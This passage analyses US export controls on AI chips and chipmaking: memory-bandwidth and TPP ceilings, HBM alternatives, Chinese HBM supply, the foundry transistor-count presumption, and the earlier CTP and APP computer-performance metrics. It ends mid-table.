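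On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing and said the requirement also covered any other chip achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The company later took a charge of about $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The government did not amend the published control entry, so other companies had to learn the limits privately. According to the *Financial Times*, Intel told Chinese customers that a chip needed a licence at 1,400 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input and output, or 1,700 GB/s for both together.

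That summer the government agreed to let H20 sales resume. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, suspects China's public lack of interest in the H20 was a tactic to win approval for a much more powerful chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X, to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra.

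### Two ceilings and the word "DRAM"

The January 2026 rule that carried out this policy set a published threshold for memory bandwidth. BIS reviews an application to export a chip to China or Macau case by case if the chip's TPP is under 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is under 6,500 GB/s. BIS presumes denial for chips above either limit.

| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both ceilings |
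|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Groq, first chip | 6,000 | 0 | Yes |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | About 253,000 | 0 on the wafer | No |

BIS evidently set both ceilings slightly above the MI325X. It also requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment and confirm the TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and DRAM capacity that the exporter declared.

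The definition counts both HBM inside the package and graphics memory (GDDR) outside it. Bandwidth to DRAM that the chip reaches over a network may count as interconnect bandwidth instead of memory bandwidth, but the exporter has to include it in one of the two figures.

The rule's ceiling on total DRAM bandwidth leaves out SRAM, the faster kind of memory that designers build into the processor. Groq's first chip reads its SRAM at about 80,000 GB/s, 12 times the ceiling, but it has no DRAM, so its total DRAM bandwidth is zero. The ceiling would therefore not affect an application to export the chip, though the application would still have to meet the rule's other conditions, and BIS could still refuse it.

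Deleting the word "DRAM" would put nearly every modern accelerator over the ceiling, because every GPU has small SRAM stores beside its arithmetic units. The H100's first-level stores together deliver about 30,000 GB/s. BIS would instead need to specify which memory counts, perhaps the memory that holds the model's weights. But which memory holds the weights depends on the model and on how many chips share it, which the exporter may not know.

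### Designs without a separate stack

The HBM entry fits a processor with memory stacks beside it. The table compares that arrangement with four others.

| Where the weights are | Is there a separate controlled item? | Does another rule cover the processor? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM beside the processor | Yes, until packaging | Yes, by TPP | Money |
| SRAM in the processor | No | Yes, by TPP | Capacity |
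| LPDDR or GDDR | No, its density is too low | Yes, by TPP | Bandwidth |
| DRAM bonded onto the processor | Possibly, before bonding | Yes, by TPP | Heat, yield and capacity |
| Memory that computes | Depends on which bandwidth counts | Usually not, because TPP is tiny | Capacity |

HBM is expensive enough to make the alternatives attractive. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon AI chips rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025.

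An SRAM cell normally needs six transistors, while a DRAM cell needs one transistor and a capacitor. On a 5-nanometre process, an SRAM cell covers about 0.021 square micrometres, so a gigabyte takes 168 square millimetres, not counting wiring. Matching the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory would take over 13,000 square millimetres, about the area of 16 H100 dies.

Companies that use SRAM therefore spread a model over many chips. The 70-gigabyte model needs 305 of Groq's first chips or two of Cerebras's wafers. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 for a reported $20 billion, and the following March it announced Groq 3, a chip with 500 megabytes of SRAM and a bandwidth of 150,000 GB/s. A rack of 256 of these chips holds 128 gigabytes, less than half the HBM in one of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. Nvidia sells the racks to work alongside those GPUs, so customers can use SRAM for speed and HBM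 for capacity.

The HBM control doesn't affect these chips, but Chinese designers can't easily switch to SRAM because it takes up space on advanced logic wafers, which are also scarce in China.

Huawei's current accelerator, the Ascend 950, is the clearest example of how much slower ordinary memory is than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI describes two versions with the same processor dies. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes of fast memory at 4,000 GB/s, while the 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory at 1,600 GB/s. Epoch infers from the 950PR's specifications and a purported photograph that its memory is closer to LPDDR than to HBM.

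The 950PR can generate at most 23 tokens per second for one user of the 70-billion-weight model, and the 950DT at most 57. The two chips process prompts at nearly the same speed, because the computation takes much longer than reading the weights. A prompt of 8,000 tokens takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 1.1 seconds at the chips' 8-bit peak, while the 950PR reads the weights once in 0.04 seconds. Huawei sells the 950PR for this prompt-processing stage, called prefill.

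American companies make similar products. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 performs about 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and has 1,600 GB/s of GDDR7 bandwidth. Its memory chips are far below the HBM threshold, but its TPP of 8,000 puts the processor in the stricter group. Qualcomm's AI200 card, announced in October 2025, has 768 GB of LPDDR, more than five times the H200's memory capacity. Ordinary memory makes sense for customers who care more about capacity and price than about speed for each user.

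**DRAM bonded onto logic.** In a conventional package, data enters the processor through its edges. Doubling the length of a die's sides quadruples its area but only doubles its perimeter, so computing capacity grows faster than the connections that supply it with data. Bonding memory directly onto the face of the processor lets the number of connections grow with the area. The American start-up d-Matrix said in August 2025 that it had a working test chip of this kind. Epoch reports that Huawei makes the same geometric argument for stacking, although it doesn't expect any stacked Ascend chip before 2030.

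The HBM entry applies differently depending on who bonds the memory to the logic. Suppose a memory company sells a DRAM die of 100 square millimetres with 10,000 data connections, each carrying 1 gigabit per second. Its bandwidth is 1,250 GB/s, and its bandwidth density is 12.5 GB/s per square millimetre. The die would probably need a licence even though it isn't a stack, because the entry includes DRAM circuits that don't follow the HBM standard. If one company makes both layers and bonds them in one factory, it never ships the memory separately, and only the rules for processors apply to the finished chip. The die's bandwidth is also harder to measure than HBM's, because a bare die may have no rated speed until an engineer chooses the logic that will drive it. The January 2026 ceiling handles this design better, since bonded DRAM counts toward total DRAM bandwidth wherever it is.

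One drawback is limited capacity. At the density TechInsights measured for CXMT's DRAM, a single layer covering an 800-square-millimetre processor would hold about 24 gigabytes, before subtracting space for connections. More layers add capacity but trap heat, and DRAM loses its charge faster when it is hot. A defect in any layer can also ruin the whole stack. However, bonding is one of the few advanced techniques for which China can still import most of the tools, according to Epoch.

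**Memory that computes.** Some memory makers put small arithmetic units inside the DRAM, next to the cells. In 2022, SK Hynix demonstrated a graphics-memory chip of this type that performs a trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers takes two operations per weight, so the chip uses half a trillion two-byte weights per second and reads its own cells at about 1,000 GB/s. Its external connection carries only 64 GB/s.

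If the package covers 170 square millimetres, its bandwidth density is 0.4 using external bandwidth and 5.9 using internal bandwidth. The technical note refers only to "memory bandwidth" and doesn't specify which to use. Data sheets normally give the external figure, so the chip is probably outside the entry. Its TPP is 16, a hundredth of the lowest threshold in the processor rules. The total DRAM bandwidth in the January rule doesn't capture the chip either, because that measures traffic between a chip and its DRAM, and this chip does its arithmetic inside the DRAM.

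The 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits would need 140 of these one-gigabyte chips. Together they would have a TPP of only 2,240, but they could in principle read the whole model 1,000 times per second. Communication between the chips would slow them down a lot, and the arithmetic units take up space that could have held data. A similar Samsung product stored 6 gigabytes in a stack that would otherwise have held 8. Nobody has yet served a leading model this way, so the gap in the definitions is mostly theoretical for now.

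### Whether HBM holds back Chinese chips

BIS justified the control by saying that Chinese accelerators depended on imported HBM. Current evidence mostly supports this. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, and matches each model to a likely source of memory.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary DRAM, similar to LPDDR |
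| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM from foreign stockpiles, with some help from smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16 percent of the chips would use Chinese HBM. Stockpiles explain why the control took so long to have an effect. Grunewald and Akula report that Chinese companies bought about 6 million Samsung stacks while Washington was signalling that controls were coming, and another 7 million in the month before they took effect. At eight stacks per chip, the 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch expects the stockpiles to run out this year.

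Estimates of Chinese HBM production differ widely. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues named HBM as the bottleneck in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, projected that CXMT would make 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Grunewald and Akula's best guess is 7 million "dies", enough for about 600,000 chips. They evidently mean stacks, since 7 million stacks at eight per chip and a 70 percent yield make 612,500 chips. Epoch's figure is close to SemiAnalysis's but doesn't independently support it, because Epoch took its estimates of CXMT's HBM capacity from SemiAnalysis.

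Reports from the end of 2026 support the lower figures. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) finds that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes HBM in volume, and that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming a source. *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that CXMT has begun limited production of HBM3E, and that 20 to 30 percent of its output is usable, compared with roughly 70 percent at SK Hynix.

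Huawei's decision to put slower memory on half of its chips also suggests an HBM shortage, but only weakly, because separate chips for prefill make sense even for companies with plenty of HBM. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, the 910C, but nearly the same specifications as Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000.

More HBM wouldn't bring Huawei level with Nvidia. Epoch estimates that Huawei's total output in 2026 will equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, and Nvidia's 23 million. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times the HBM it will get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, an amount Epoch calls implausible, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output that year. Epoch also expects the bottleneck to shift. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM, counting only Chinese supply for Huawei, shrinks from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte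 of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold.

The January 2026 policy partly works against the HBM control, because each H200 contains six stacks of HBM3E. If Nvidia sold China 200,000 H200s, they would contain 1.2 million stacks, more than half of what SemiAnalysis projected CXMT would produce in the whole year. Grunewald and Akula think the two policies can still be compatible. Selling the H200 is partly meant to draw Chinese customers away from Huawei, and that works better if Huawei can't get the memory it needs to compete. But if the aim is to limit how much AI China can run, six stacks in an H200 matter as much as six imported separately.

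## Manufacturing controls based on process node and transistor count

The United States also controls chip manufacturing, because keeping accelerators and memory stacks out of China achieves little if a factory there can make its own, or if a foundry abroad makes them for a customer who hides what they are. The parameters in these controls describe how a factory builds a chip rather than how fast the chip runs. Rules from 2022 restrict what companies can supply to advanced factories in China. Under rules from January 2025, foundries elsewhere must assume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled datacentre chip until a trusted party shows otherwise.

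### The advanced-node definition

The restrictions on factories depend on the term "advanced-node integrated circuit". A chip is one if it meets any test for its type:

| Type of chip | Tests |
|---|---|
| Logic | Non-planar transistors, or a process node of 16/14 nanometres or less |
| NAND flash (storage) | 128 layers or more |
| DRAM (working memory) | Cell area below 0.0026 square micrometres, density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 vertical connections per die |

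BIS takes the 16/14-nanometre label from a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap. The DRAM limits in BIS (2024) also came from a roadmap figure, and the agency soon had to widen them because the roadmap described a theoretical model and real cells of that generation were larger. The logic test still relies on the roadmap, but an error there would matter less because anyone with an electron microscope can check for non-planar transistors.

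BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires exporters to get a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, even a replacement pump, if they know it will help make chips at a plant that produces advanced-node chips in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement covers the whole plant, so the pump needs a licence even if it serves an older production line there. If exporters don't know what the plant makes, they need a licence only for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. They also need one for design software if they know someone will use it to design an advanced-node chip for production in those countries.

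A separate section uses the same definition to restrict what Americans may do to support such plants. BIS also had controls on certain foreign-made equipment that applied to named companies, and in January 2025 it extended them to any plant in these countries that makes advanced logic or DRAM. Packaging and testing don't count as production as long as they leave the chip's technology level unchanged.

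BIS made its last known change to the definition itself in January 2025. Its summary of the November 2026 rule lists changes to the foundry presumption but none to these tests.

### The foundry presumption

BIS published the foundry rule the day after the AI Diffusion rule, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* notes. The two rules are separate, and the foundry rule stayed in force when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion rule.

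The presumption applies when a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip that is made at 16/14 nanometres or below or has non-planar transistors. The company must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a, the stricter group of controlled processors, and that its designer made or marketed it for datacentres. A phone processor starts out under the same presumption as an AI accelerator. The presumption doesn't bind anyone else in the supply chain, so a designer who sells finished chips calculates the chips' scores instead.

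A foundry or packager can rebut it in three ways:

| Who vouches for the chip | What they must state | Change in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer | Its TPP and performance density are outside 3A090.a | None |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip outside China, Macau and other embargoed countries | Its transistor count is below the limit | Closed to designers in certain countries |
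| A packaging company on BIS's approved list | Its transistor count is below the limit | Closed to designers in certain countries |

Approved designers are companies that US officials have vetted. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put 33 companies on its first list, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, IBM and Cerebras, but not Groq, Taalas or Mythic. Authorised designers are unvetted companies that have headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries and no Chinese parent. They give information about themselves and their chips to the foundry, which reports it to BIS every quarter.

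That second status will soon be harder to keep. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, only designers who have applied for approval can be authorised, and only for 180 days. BIS expected the extension to bring 75 more requests for advisory opinions and 20 more approved designers.

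The second and third routes depend on the transistor count, which is limited to 30 billion for the whole package. If the package contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The January 2025 text mentions exports "completed in 2027" and then those in 2029 or later, so it sets no higher limit for 2028. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to cover 2028 as well. Under another paragraph of the same note, foundries are to presume that chips *below* the limits are controlled, but BIS's explanation of the rule refers to chips *exceeding* them.

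이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that the November 2026 rule closed both transistor-count routes to designers if they or their ultimate parents are in the country groups of concern, which include China and Russia. It also closed them to designers in the five countries that the rule added to the chip controls, which include Singapore. 이 says the rule aims to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from dividing an AI chip into parts with low transistor counts and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. A start-up in Singapore with a small spiking chip at 12 nanometres now needs vetting, or its foundry needs a licence, however few transistors the chip has.

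In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the worldwide licence requirement for chips in 3A090.a, so the presumption now matters mainly for shipments to the listed countries. These include Malaysia, a centre of chip packaging, so the presumption still applies when a Taiwanese foundry sends a German designer's wafers there.

### Counting the transistors

The legal term is "aggregated approximated transistor count". For each die made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, the foundry multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. It then adds up the results for all the dies in the package. Dies from older planar processes count as zero.

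Suppose a package holds three dies: a 280-square-millimetre processor on a 7-nanometre process, a 150-square-millimetre input/output die on a 14-nanometre process, and a 400-square-millimetre photonic die on an older planar line. With common density estimates of 91 million and 33 million transistors per square millimetre, the count is

$$280 \times 0.091 + 150 \times 0.033 + 0 = 25.5 + 5.0 = 30.4 \text{ billion}$$

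which is slightly over the limit. BIS allows a second method for close cases, in which the foundry estimates the number from the design file with standard verification software. If that gives 18 billion for the processor and 3 billion for the other die, the total is 21 billion and the foundry can rebut the presumption.

BIS warns that the area method can give a figure well above the true transistor count. For Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip of 826 square millimetres, it gives 75 billion, while Nvidia lists 54 billion. The method can also give too low a figure. For Groq's first chip, which measures 725 square millimetres on a 14-nanometre process, it gives about 24 billion, while Groq lists 26.8 billion. This is probably because the chip has a large on-chip memory, and memory cells pack transistors more tightly than logic does. The rule doesn't specify whether "transistor density" means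 the density of logic, memory or a mixture. This makes little difference for GPUs, but it could change the result for a chip that is mostly memory.

### Why BIS chose node and count

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that foundries had trouble detecting customers who misrepresented a chip's performance. But a foundry knows the process node because it runs the process itself, and it can establish the transistor count with the packaging company's help.

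BIS had already used a transistor count as a warning sign. From October 2023, it told foundries to investigate orders for products with both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. By January 2025, the agency had concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could reach the performance threshold, and that the warning sign did not help foundries identify them. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

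BIS wrote in the rule that this risk was "not hypothetical" but named no case. A few months earlier, the analysis firm TechInsights had reportedly found a die from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside a Huawei accelerator. Press reports traced the order to Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which denied any business with Huawei.

The new limit of 30 billion transistors is stricter, but transistor count is still a rough guide to performance. The table shows each chip's TPP divided by the transistor count its maker reports, and the TPP a chip with 30 billion transistors would have at the same ratio.

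| Chip | Transistors (billions) | TPP per billion | TPP at 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 54 | 92 | 2,800 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 198 | 5,900 |
| Nvidia B300 | 208 | 288 | 8,700 |
| Groq, first chip | 26.8 | 224 | 6,700 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 4,000 | 63 | 1,900 |
| Taalas HC1 | 53 | At least 41 | At least 1,200 |
| Photonic processor | About 50 | 21 | 630 |

BIS said a chip is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip if an approved packager confirms that it is under the transistor limit. Groq's first chip is an exception. It has fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM, but its TPP is 6,000, above the main threshold of 4,800. Rebutting the presumption doesn't change the chip's performance, so an exporter who knows its TPP would still need a licence wherever 3A090.a requires one. But a foundry that relies on the transistor count doesn't have to find out the TPP.

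The ratio of TPP to transistor count has also risen with each generation of Nvidia chips in the table, and the transistor limits are due to rise too. At the B300's ratio, 40 billion transistors would give a TPP of about 11,500. BIS probably scheduled the increases because ordinary processors are also gaining transistors. Apple's M4, a chip for tablets and laptops, had 28 billion in 2024. The higher limits don't apply to packages with HBM, which most GPU-like designs use, but a design that holds its weights in on-chip memory, as Groq's does, would benefit from them.

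### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US industry by revenue, told BIS that the rule covered many harmless chips. It asked for an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it said were unlikely to train AI. That is true of most such chips, but a 10-billion-transistor die with the H100's ratio of performance to transistors would score about 2,000, and with the H100's performance density it would be in the stricter group. The association's fallback proposal handles this case better because it would exempt only small chips that have neither HBM nor an equivalent such as a die-to-die connection.

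It also asked BIS to exclude "dummy" transistors, which do nothing electrically. Designers add them so that etching and polishing affect the whole die evenly. The association said the rule gave no guidance on them, but a technical note tells foundries to count "both active and passive" transistors in the design file, which suggests that dummies count. If a tenth of a chip's transistors were dummies, 28 billion working ones would mean 31 billion in total. (The area method includes dummies automatically, because it looks only at how many transistors could fit.)

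A third request concerned multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. The association proposed exempting them, accepting the foundry's own transistor count, or allowing each customer up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run without an approved packager. It argued that each die's transistor count is fixed by the time the foundry ships it. That is correct, but the rule applies to the finished package, which can hold several dies. 600 dies as powerful as Groq's would have a combined TPP of 3.6 million, equal to that of about 230 H100s. A limit of a few dozen dies might have been easier to defend.

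This request matters more to unusual hardware than to GPUs, because university groups and start-ups often test new designs on shared wafers. The association wanted a similar exemption for test chips that a foundry makes to check its own processes. It also raised a timing problem, since the foundry needs the packager's statement about the finished chip before it can send the packager the wafers.

BIS does not appear to have granted these requests. Its April 2026 rule changed only the deadline for designers, and its summary of the November rule mentions fewer ways to rebut the presumption but no exemptions for small chips or prototypes. The comment period on the November rule is still open, so the industry can ask again. BIS could easily settle whether an approved company's subsidiaries share its status. The association raised this question mainly for packaging companies, but it now affects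 Taalas, which AMD owns.

### The nodes of analog, photonic and spiking chips

The presumption begins with the manufacturing process, and many unusual chips use processes that are too old for it.

| Chip | Type | Process | Transistors that count (billions) | Presumption applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRRAM | Analog | 130 nm | 0 | No |
| Mythic M1076 | Analog | 40 nm | 0 | No |
| IBM TrueNorth | Spiking | 28 nm | 0 of 5.4 | No |
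| SpiNNaker2 | Spiking | 22 nm | 0 | No |
| IBM analog chip | Analog | 14 nm | About 5, by area | Yes |
| Intel Loihi 2 | Spiking | Intel 4 | 2.3 | Yes |
| IBM NorthPole | Brain-inspired, digital | 12 nm | 22 | Yes |
| Photonic processor | Photonic, with digital control | 12 nm control chips | About 50 | Yes |

Chipmakers have physical reasons for using older production lines. The infrared light in most photonic chips needs channels several hundred nanometres wide, so smaller transistors don't make the optical parts smaller. Mythic's chips store weights in flash memory cells, which manufacturers have struggled to build into logic chips at process nodes below about 28 nanometres.

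On the first test, definition, the node measure works well for spiking chips, since most of them are ordinary digital circuits. It works badly for a purely optical die, which may have no transistors and whose process name often takes its number from the electronic process that the factory adapted. It is also unclear whether a grid of resistors is a "logic" circuit, though in practice the chip's classification probably depends on the control circuits beside the grid. A separate definition for semiconductor subsidies, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, addresses some of this directly. It classes "digital or analog logic" at 28 nanometres or older as an established technology, but excludes memory that uses emerging materials, such as phase-change memory. The export definition of an advanced-node chip mentions neither analog logic nor phase-change memory, so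 IBM's analog chip, which stores its weights in phase-change memory, qualifies only because of the 14-nanometre transistors around it.

The main strength of these parameters is that they are easier to check on photonic and analog hardware than any of the performance parameters. A foundry knows which process it used on such a wafer as surely as on a GPU wafer, and it can measure the die without an agreed definition of an "operation."

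Tracking is much weaker, in both directions. For digital chips, the node is a sensible first filter. Google's first AI accelerator, a 28-nanometre chip, performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 736. Even a die of the largest printable size at the same density would have a TPP of only about 1,900. But analog arithmetic can be efficient on old processes. Mythic's M1076 has a TPP of 200, uses only 3 to 4 watts and can store 80 million weights. On paper, 100 of these chips could hold a model with 8 billion weights and would have a combined TPP of 20,000, more than an H100, while using about half its power. Foundries would not have to apply the presumption to any of these chips.

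That comparison makes the analog chips look better than they are, because it leaves out the data traffic between 100 packages and the steps in a language model that are poorly suited to analog grids. Mythic has aimed the chip at tasks such as video analysis, and nobody has shown a planar analog system running a large language model at competitive speed.

Lightmatter's photonic processor is the best evidence that chips based on new physics still need advanced manufacturing, because its light-based cores depend on digital control chips. Lightmatter puts the package at about 50 billion transistors, which is well over the limit, so a foundry could rebut the presumption only through the designer's statement. Yet the processor's TPP of 1,048 is below every threshold for processors. Under the transistor count, it is more suspect than Groq's chip, whose TPP is nearly six times as high.

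IBM's analog chip shows the same dependence on a smaller scale. Each weight's cell has eight transistors, so the chip's 4.2 million weights use about 34 million transistors, less than 1 percent of the 5 billion that the area method gives. Much of the rest of the chip is converters and digital circuits. Each of the 64 grids has 256 converters, which count the pulses of an oscillator. This largely digital design shrinks with the transistors, so an older process would leave less room for weights or require slower conversion.

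Spiking chips, like other digital chips, benefit from newer manufacturing processes. Intel's first Loihi chip had about 130,000 artificial neurons on 60 square millimetres at 14 nanometres, while Loihi 2 has up to a million on 31 square millimetres. Equipment controls that keep a country at 28 nanometres would therefore hold back many spiking designs, though less than they hold back GPUs.

### Chiplets and stacking

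The rule counts transistors per package because designers increasingly build a processor from several smaller dies, called chiplets. In the earlier example of an H100 divided into four equal dies, each die would have 20 billion transistors. In one package they would total 80 billion, and the foundry could not use the transistor count to rebut the presumption. If the dies were in four separate packages on one circuit board, each package would be under the limit. Each would still fall in the stricter group because of its performance density, but a foundry using the transistor-count route wouldn't need to calculate that density.

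The rule counts transistors per package, so it does not account for the total in a system built from many chips. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine, contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Together they have about 2.6 trillion transistors, roughly the number in 33 H100s, but each package has only 2.3 billion.

Stacking can also raise the transistor count without increasing arithmetic performance. SK Hynix reportedly has TSMC make the base die of its HBM4 memory on a 12-nanometre logic process. The rule counts the transistors on every advanced logic die in the package, so read literally, it includes these base dies. If each measures 120 square millimetres, eight of them would have about 33 billion transistors by the area method, which would put the package over the limit even without a processor.

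Stacking may also make older processes more useful by bringing memory closer, so that a slower processor spends less time waiting for data. Wei Shaojun, a chip researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued in November 2025 that 14-nanometre logic bonded to 18-nanometre DRAM could rival Nvidia's 4-nanometre GPUs. This was a projection, and 14-nanometre logic is inside the US definition. A planar version at 28 nanometres would be outside the definition. It would probably be much slower, though the same bonding would help it too.

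BIS has partly prepared for this by controlling some stacking tools directly. Its January 2025 control list covers certain machines that etch the vertical channels for connections between layers, regardless of the chips' node. The plant-level control is less clear, because it exempts packaging unless it alters the chip's "technology level", and BIS doesn't say whether bonding memory or a photonic die onto finished logic does that. Companies can ask BIS for an opinion. If it judges the result by the node of each layer, it will usually find that the technology level hasn't changed, however much faster the finished stack is.

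## How earlier computer controls handled changes in design

US officials rated computers for export long before AI chips existed, and they have already had to replace one score because it no longer suited newer computer designs. That history is the best available evidence on whether a metric built around one kind of machine can be fixed.

### Composite Theoretical Performance

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control exports of about ten of the fastest computers, which they listed by name. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study paid for mainly by the US Commerce Department, describes the formula that replaced the list. CoCom, the body through which Western countries coordinated export controls, adopted it in 1990. The formula, called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), could rate anything from a personal computer to a supercomputer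 in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops).

The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) sets out the calculation in three steps. The exporter first finds *R*, the highest number of results each arithmetic unit can produce per second, in millions. Integer operations count a third as much as floating-point ones. The second step adjusts for word length, *WL*, which is the same thing as bit length:

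$$TP = R \times \left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{WL}{96}\right)$$

A 64-bit operation therefore counts as 1, a 32-bit operation as 0.67 and an 8-bit operation as 0.42. In the third step, the exporter adds up the units. The fastest counts in full, and each of the others counts at 75 percent if they all share memory. If they don't, the percentage falls as the number of units grows, to 30 percent after the 256th, and slow links can reduce it further. The exporter does not add together computers joined by an ordinary local network.

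Suppose 16 processors each produce one 64-bit floating-point result per clock tick at 200 MHz, so that each scores 200 Mtops. In one machine with shared memory, they score 200 + 15 × 0.75 × 200 = 2,450 Mtops. As 16 workstations on an office network, they score only 200 Mtops. The threshold for a supercomputer was 1,500 Mtops from 1994, so the shared-memory machine counted as a supercomputer and the network didn't, although both had the same peak rate.

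Some of these details also appear in the chip rules. If an operation used numbers of different lengths, exporters had to use the longer one, as in TPP. They also had to ignore unusually fast times for multiplying by 0 or 1, so CTP did not count speed gains from the shortcuts that sparse chips now rely on.

### Workstations and clusters

CTP worked well while fast computers were rare and their makers installed and serviced them. By the mid-1990s, a workstation with one microprocessor could match a single processor of a late-1980s Cray supercomputer. Makers had also begun to sell workstations with many processors. A customer could buy a small version below the threshold and add processor boards later without the maker knowing. Cray's CS6400 took up to 64 processors and accepted new ones while it was running.

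Clusters were harder still to control. Engineers could connect ordinary workstations over Ethernet and coordinate them with free software from the internet. Goodman and colleagues found some evidence that clusters of about 16 workstations could match more tightly integrated machines on many problems. Clusters did badly on others, such as weather prediction, because their networks were 10 to 100 times worse than a supercomputer's internal connections. The study therefore treated multiprocessor workstations, rather than clusters, as the most powerful machines that governments could no longer control. It put their performance at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995 and expected it to exceed 16,000 by the end of the decade.

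Goodman and colleagues' deeper objection to CTP was that two machines with the same score could differ greatly in usefulness. The score left out memory, for example, and slightly over half the programs in a NASA test suite were too big for any of the agency's workstations. They wrote that excluding networked computers from the formula was "a technicality that avoids, but does not resolve, the underlying problem". They suggested listing the military tasks that still needed controllable computers, then comparing each machine with those tasks on several measures, including memory and network speed.

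President Clinton relaxed the controls that October, largely on the basis of this study, according to Georgia Tech's page on *Building on the Basics*. In *Export Controls* (1998), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the study lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern could use them. The criticism was fair in part, since the authors had only about three months and acknowledged that their data were weak. But in a report at the end of 2000, GAO took much the same view of clusters as the study, judging the controls ineffective mainly because a country could link many uncontrolled computers into a powerful system.

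Officials kept the formula and raised the thresholds. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the agency now called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), raised the supercomputer threshold from the 195 Mtops set in 1991. By August 2000, the licence threshold for exports to countries like Russia and China was 28,000 Mtops. BIS's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced an increase in the control-list level to 190,000 Mtops. These thresholds had slightly different legal purposes, but from first to last they rose nearly a thousandfold in 12 years, doubling about every 15 months.

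Raising the thresholds accounted for faster processors but not for clusters, because a cluster of 1,000 workstations had the same score as one workstation no matter where officials set the limit.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

BIS replaced CTP in April 2006. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, it explained that CTP failed to distinguish systems built from cheap, widely available microprocessors from the specialised machines that mattered more to national security. The main examples were vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers at once.

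The new score, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers with at least 64 bits:

$$APP = \sum_i W_i R_i$$

*R* is each processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second. *W* is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other kind. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). BIS based the weights on the share of its peak rate that each type achieved in practice, so *W* is in effect a rough utilisation figure set in law.

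The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) includes worked examples for machines of the time. Three of them can be compared directly:

| Machine | Processors | Peak 64-bit rate (trillions per second) | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray X1E, vector processors | 1,024 | 18.4 | 16.6 |
| Cray XT3, ordinary processors on a proprietary network | 4,096 | 21.3 | 6.4 |
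| Cluster of similar processors on Ethernet | 4,096 | 21.3 | 0.006 |

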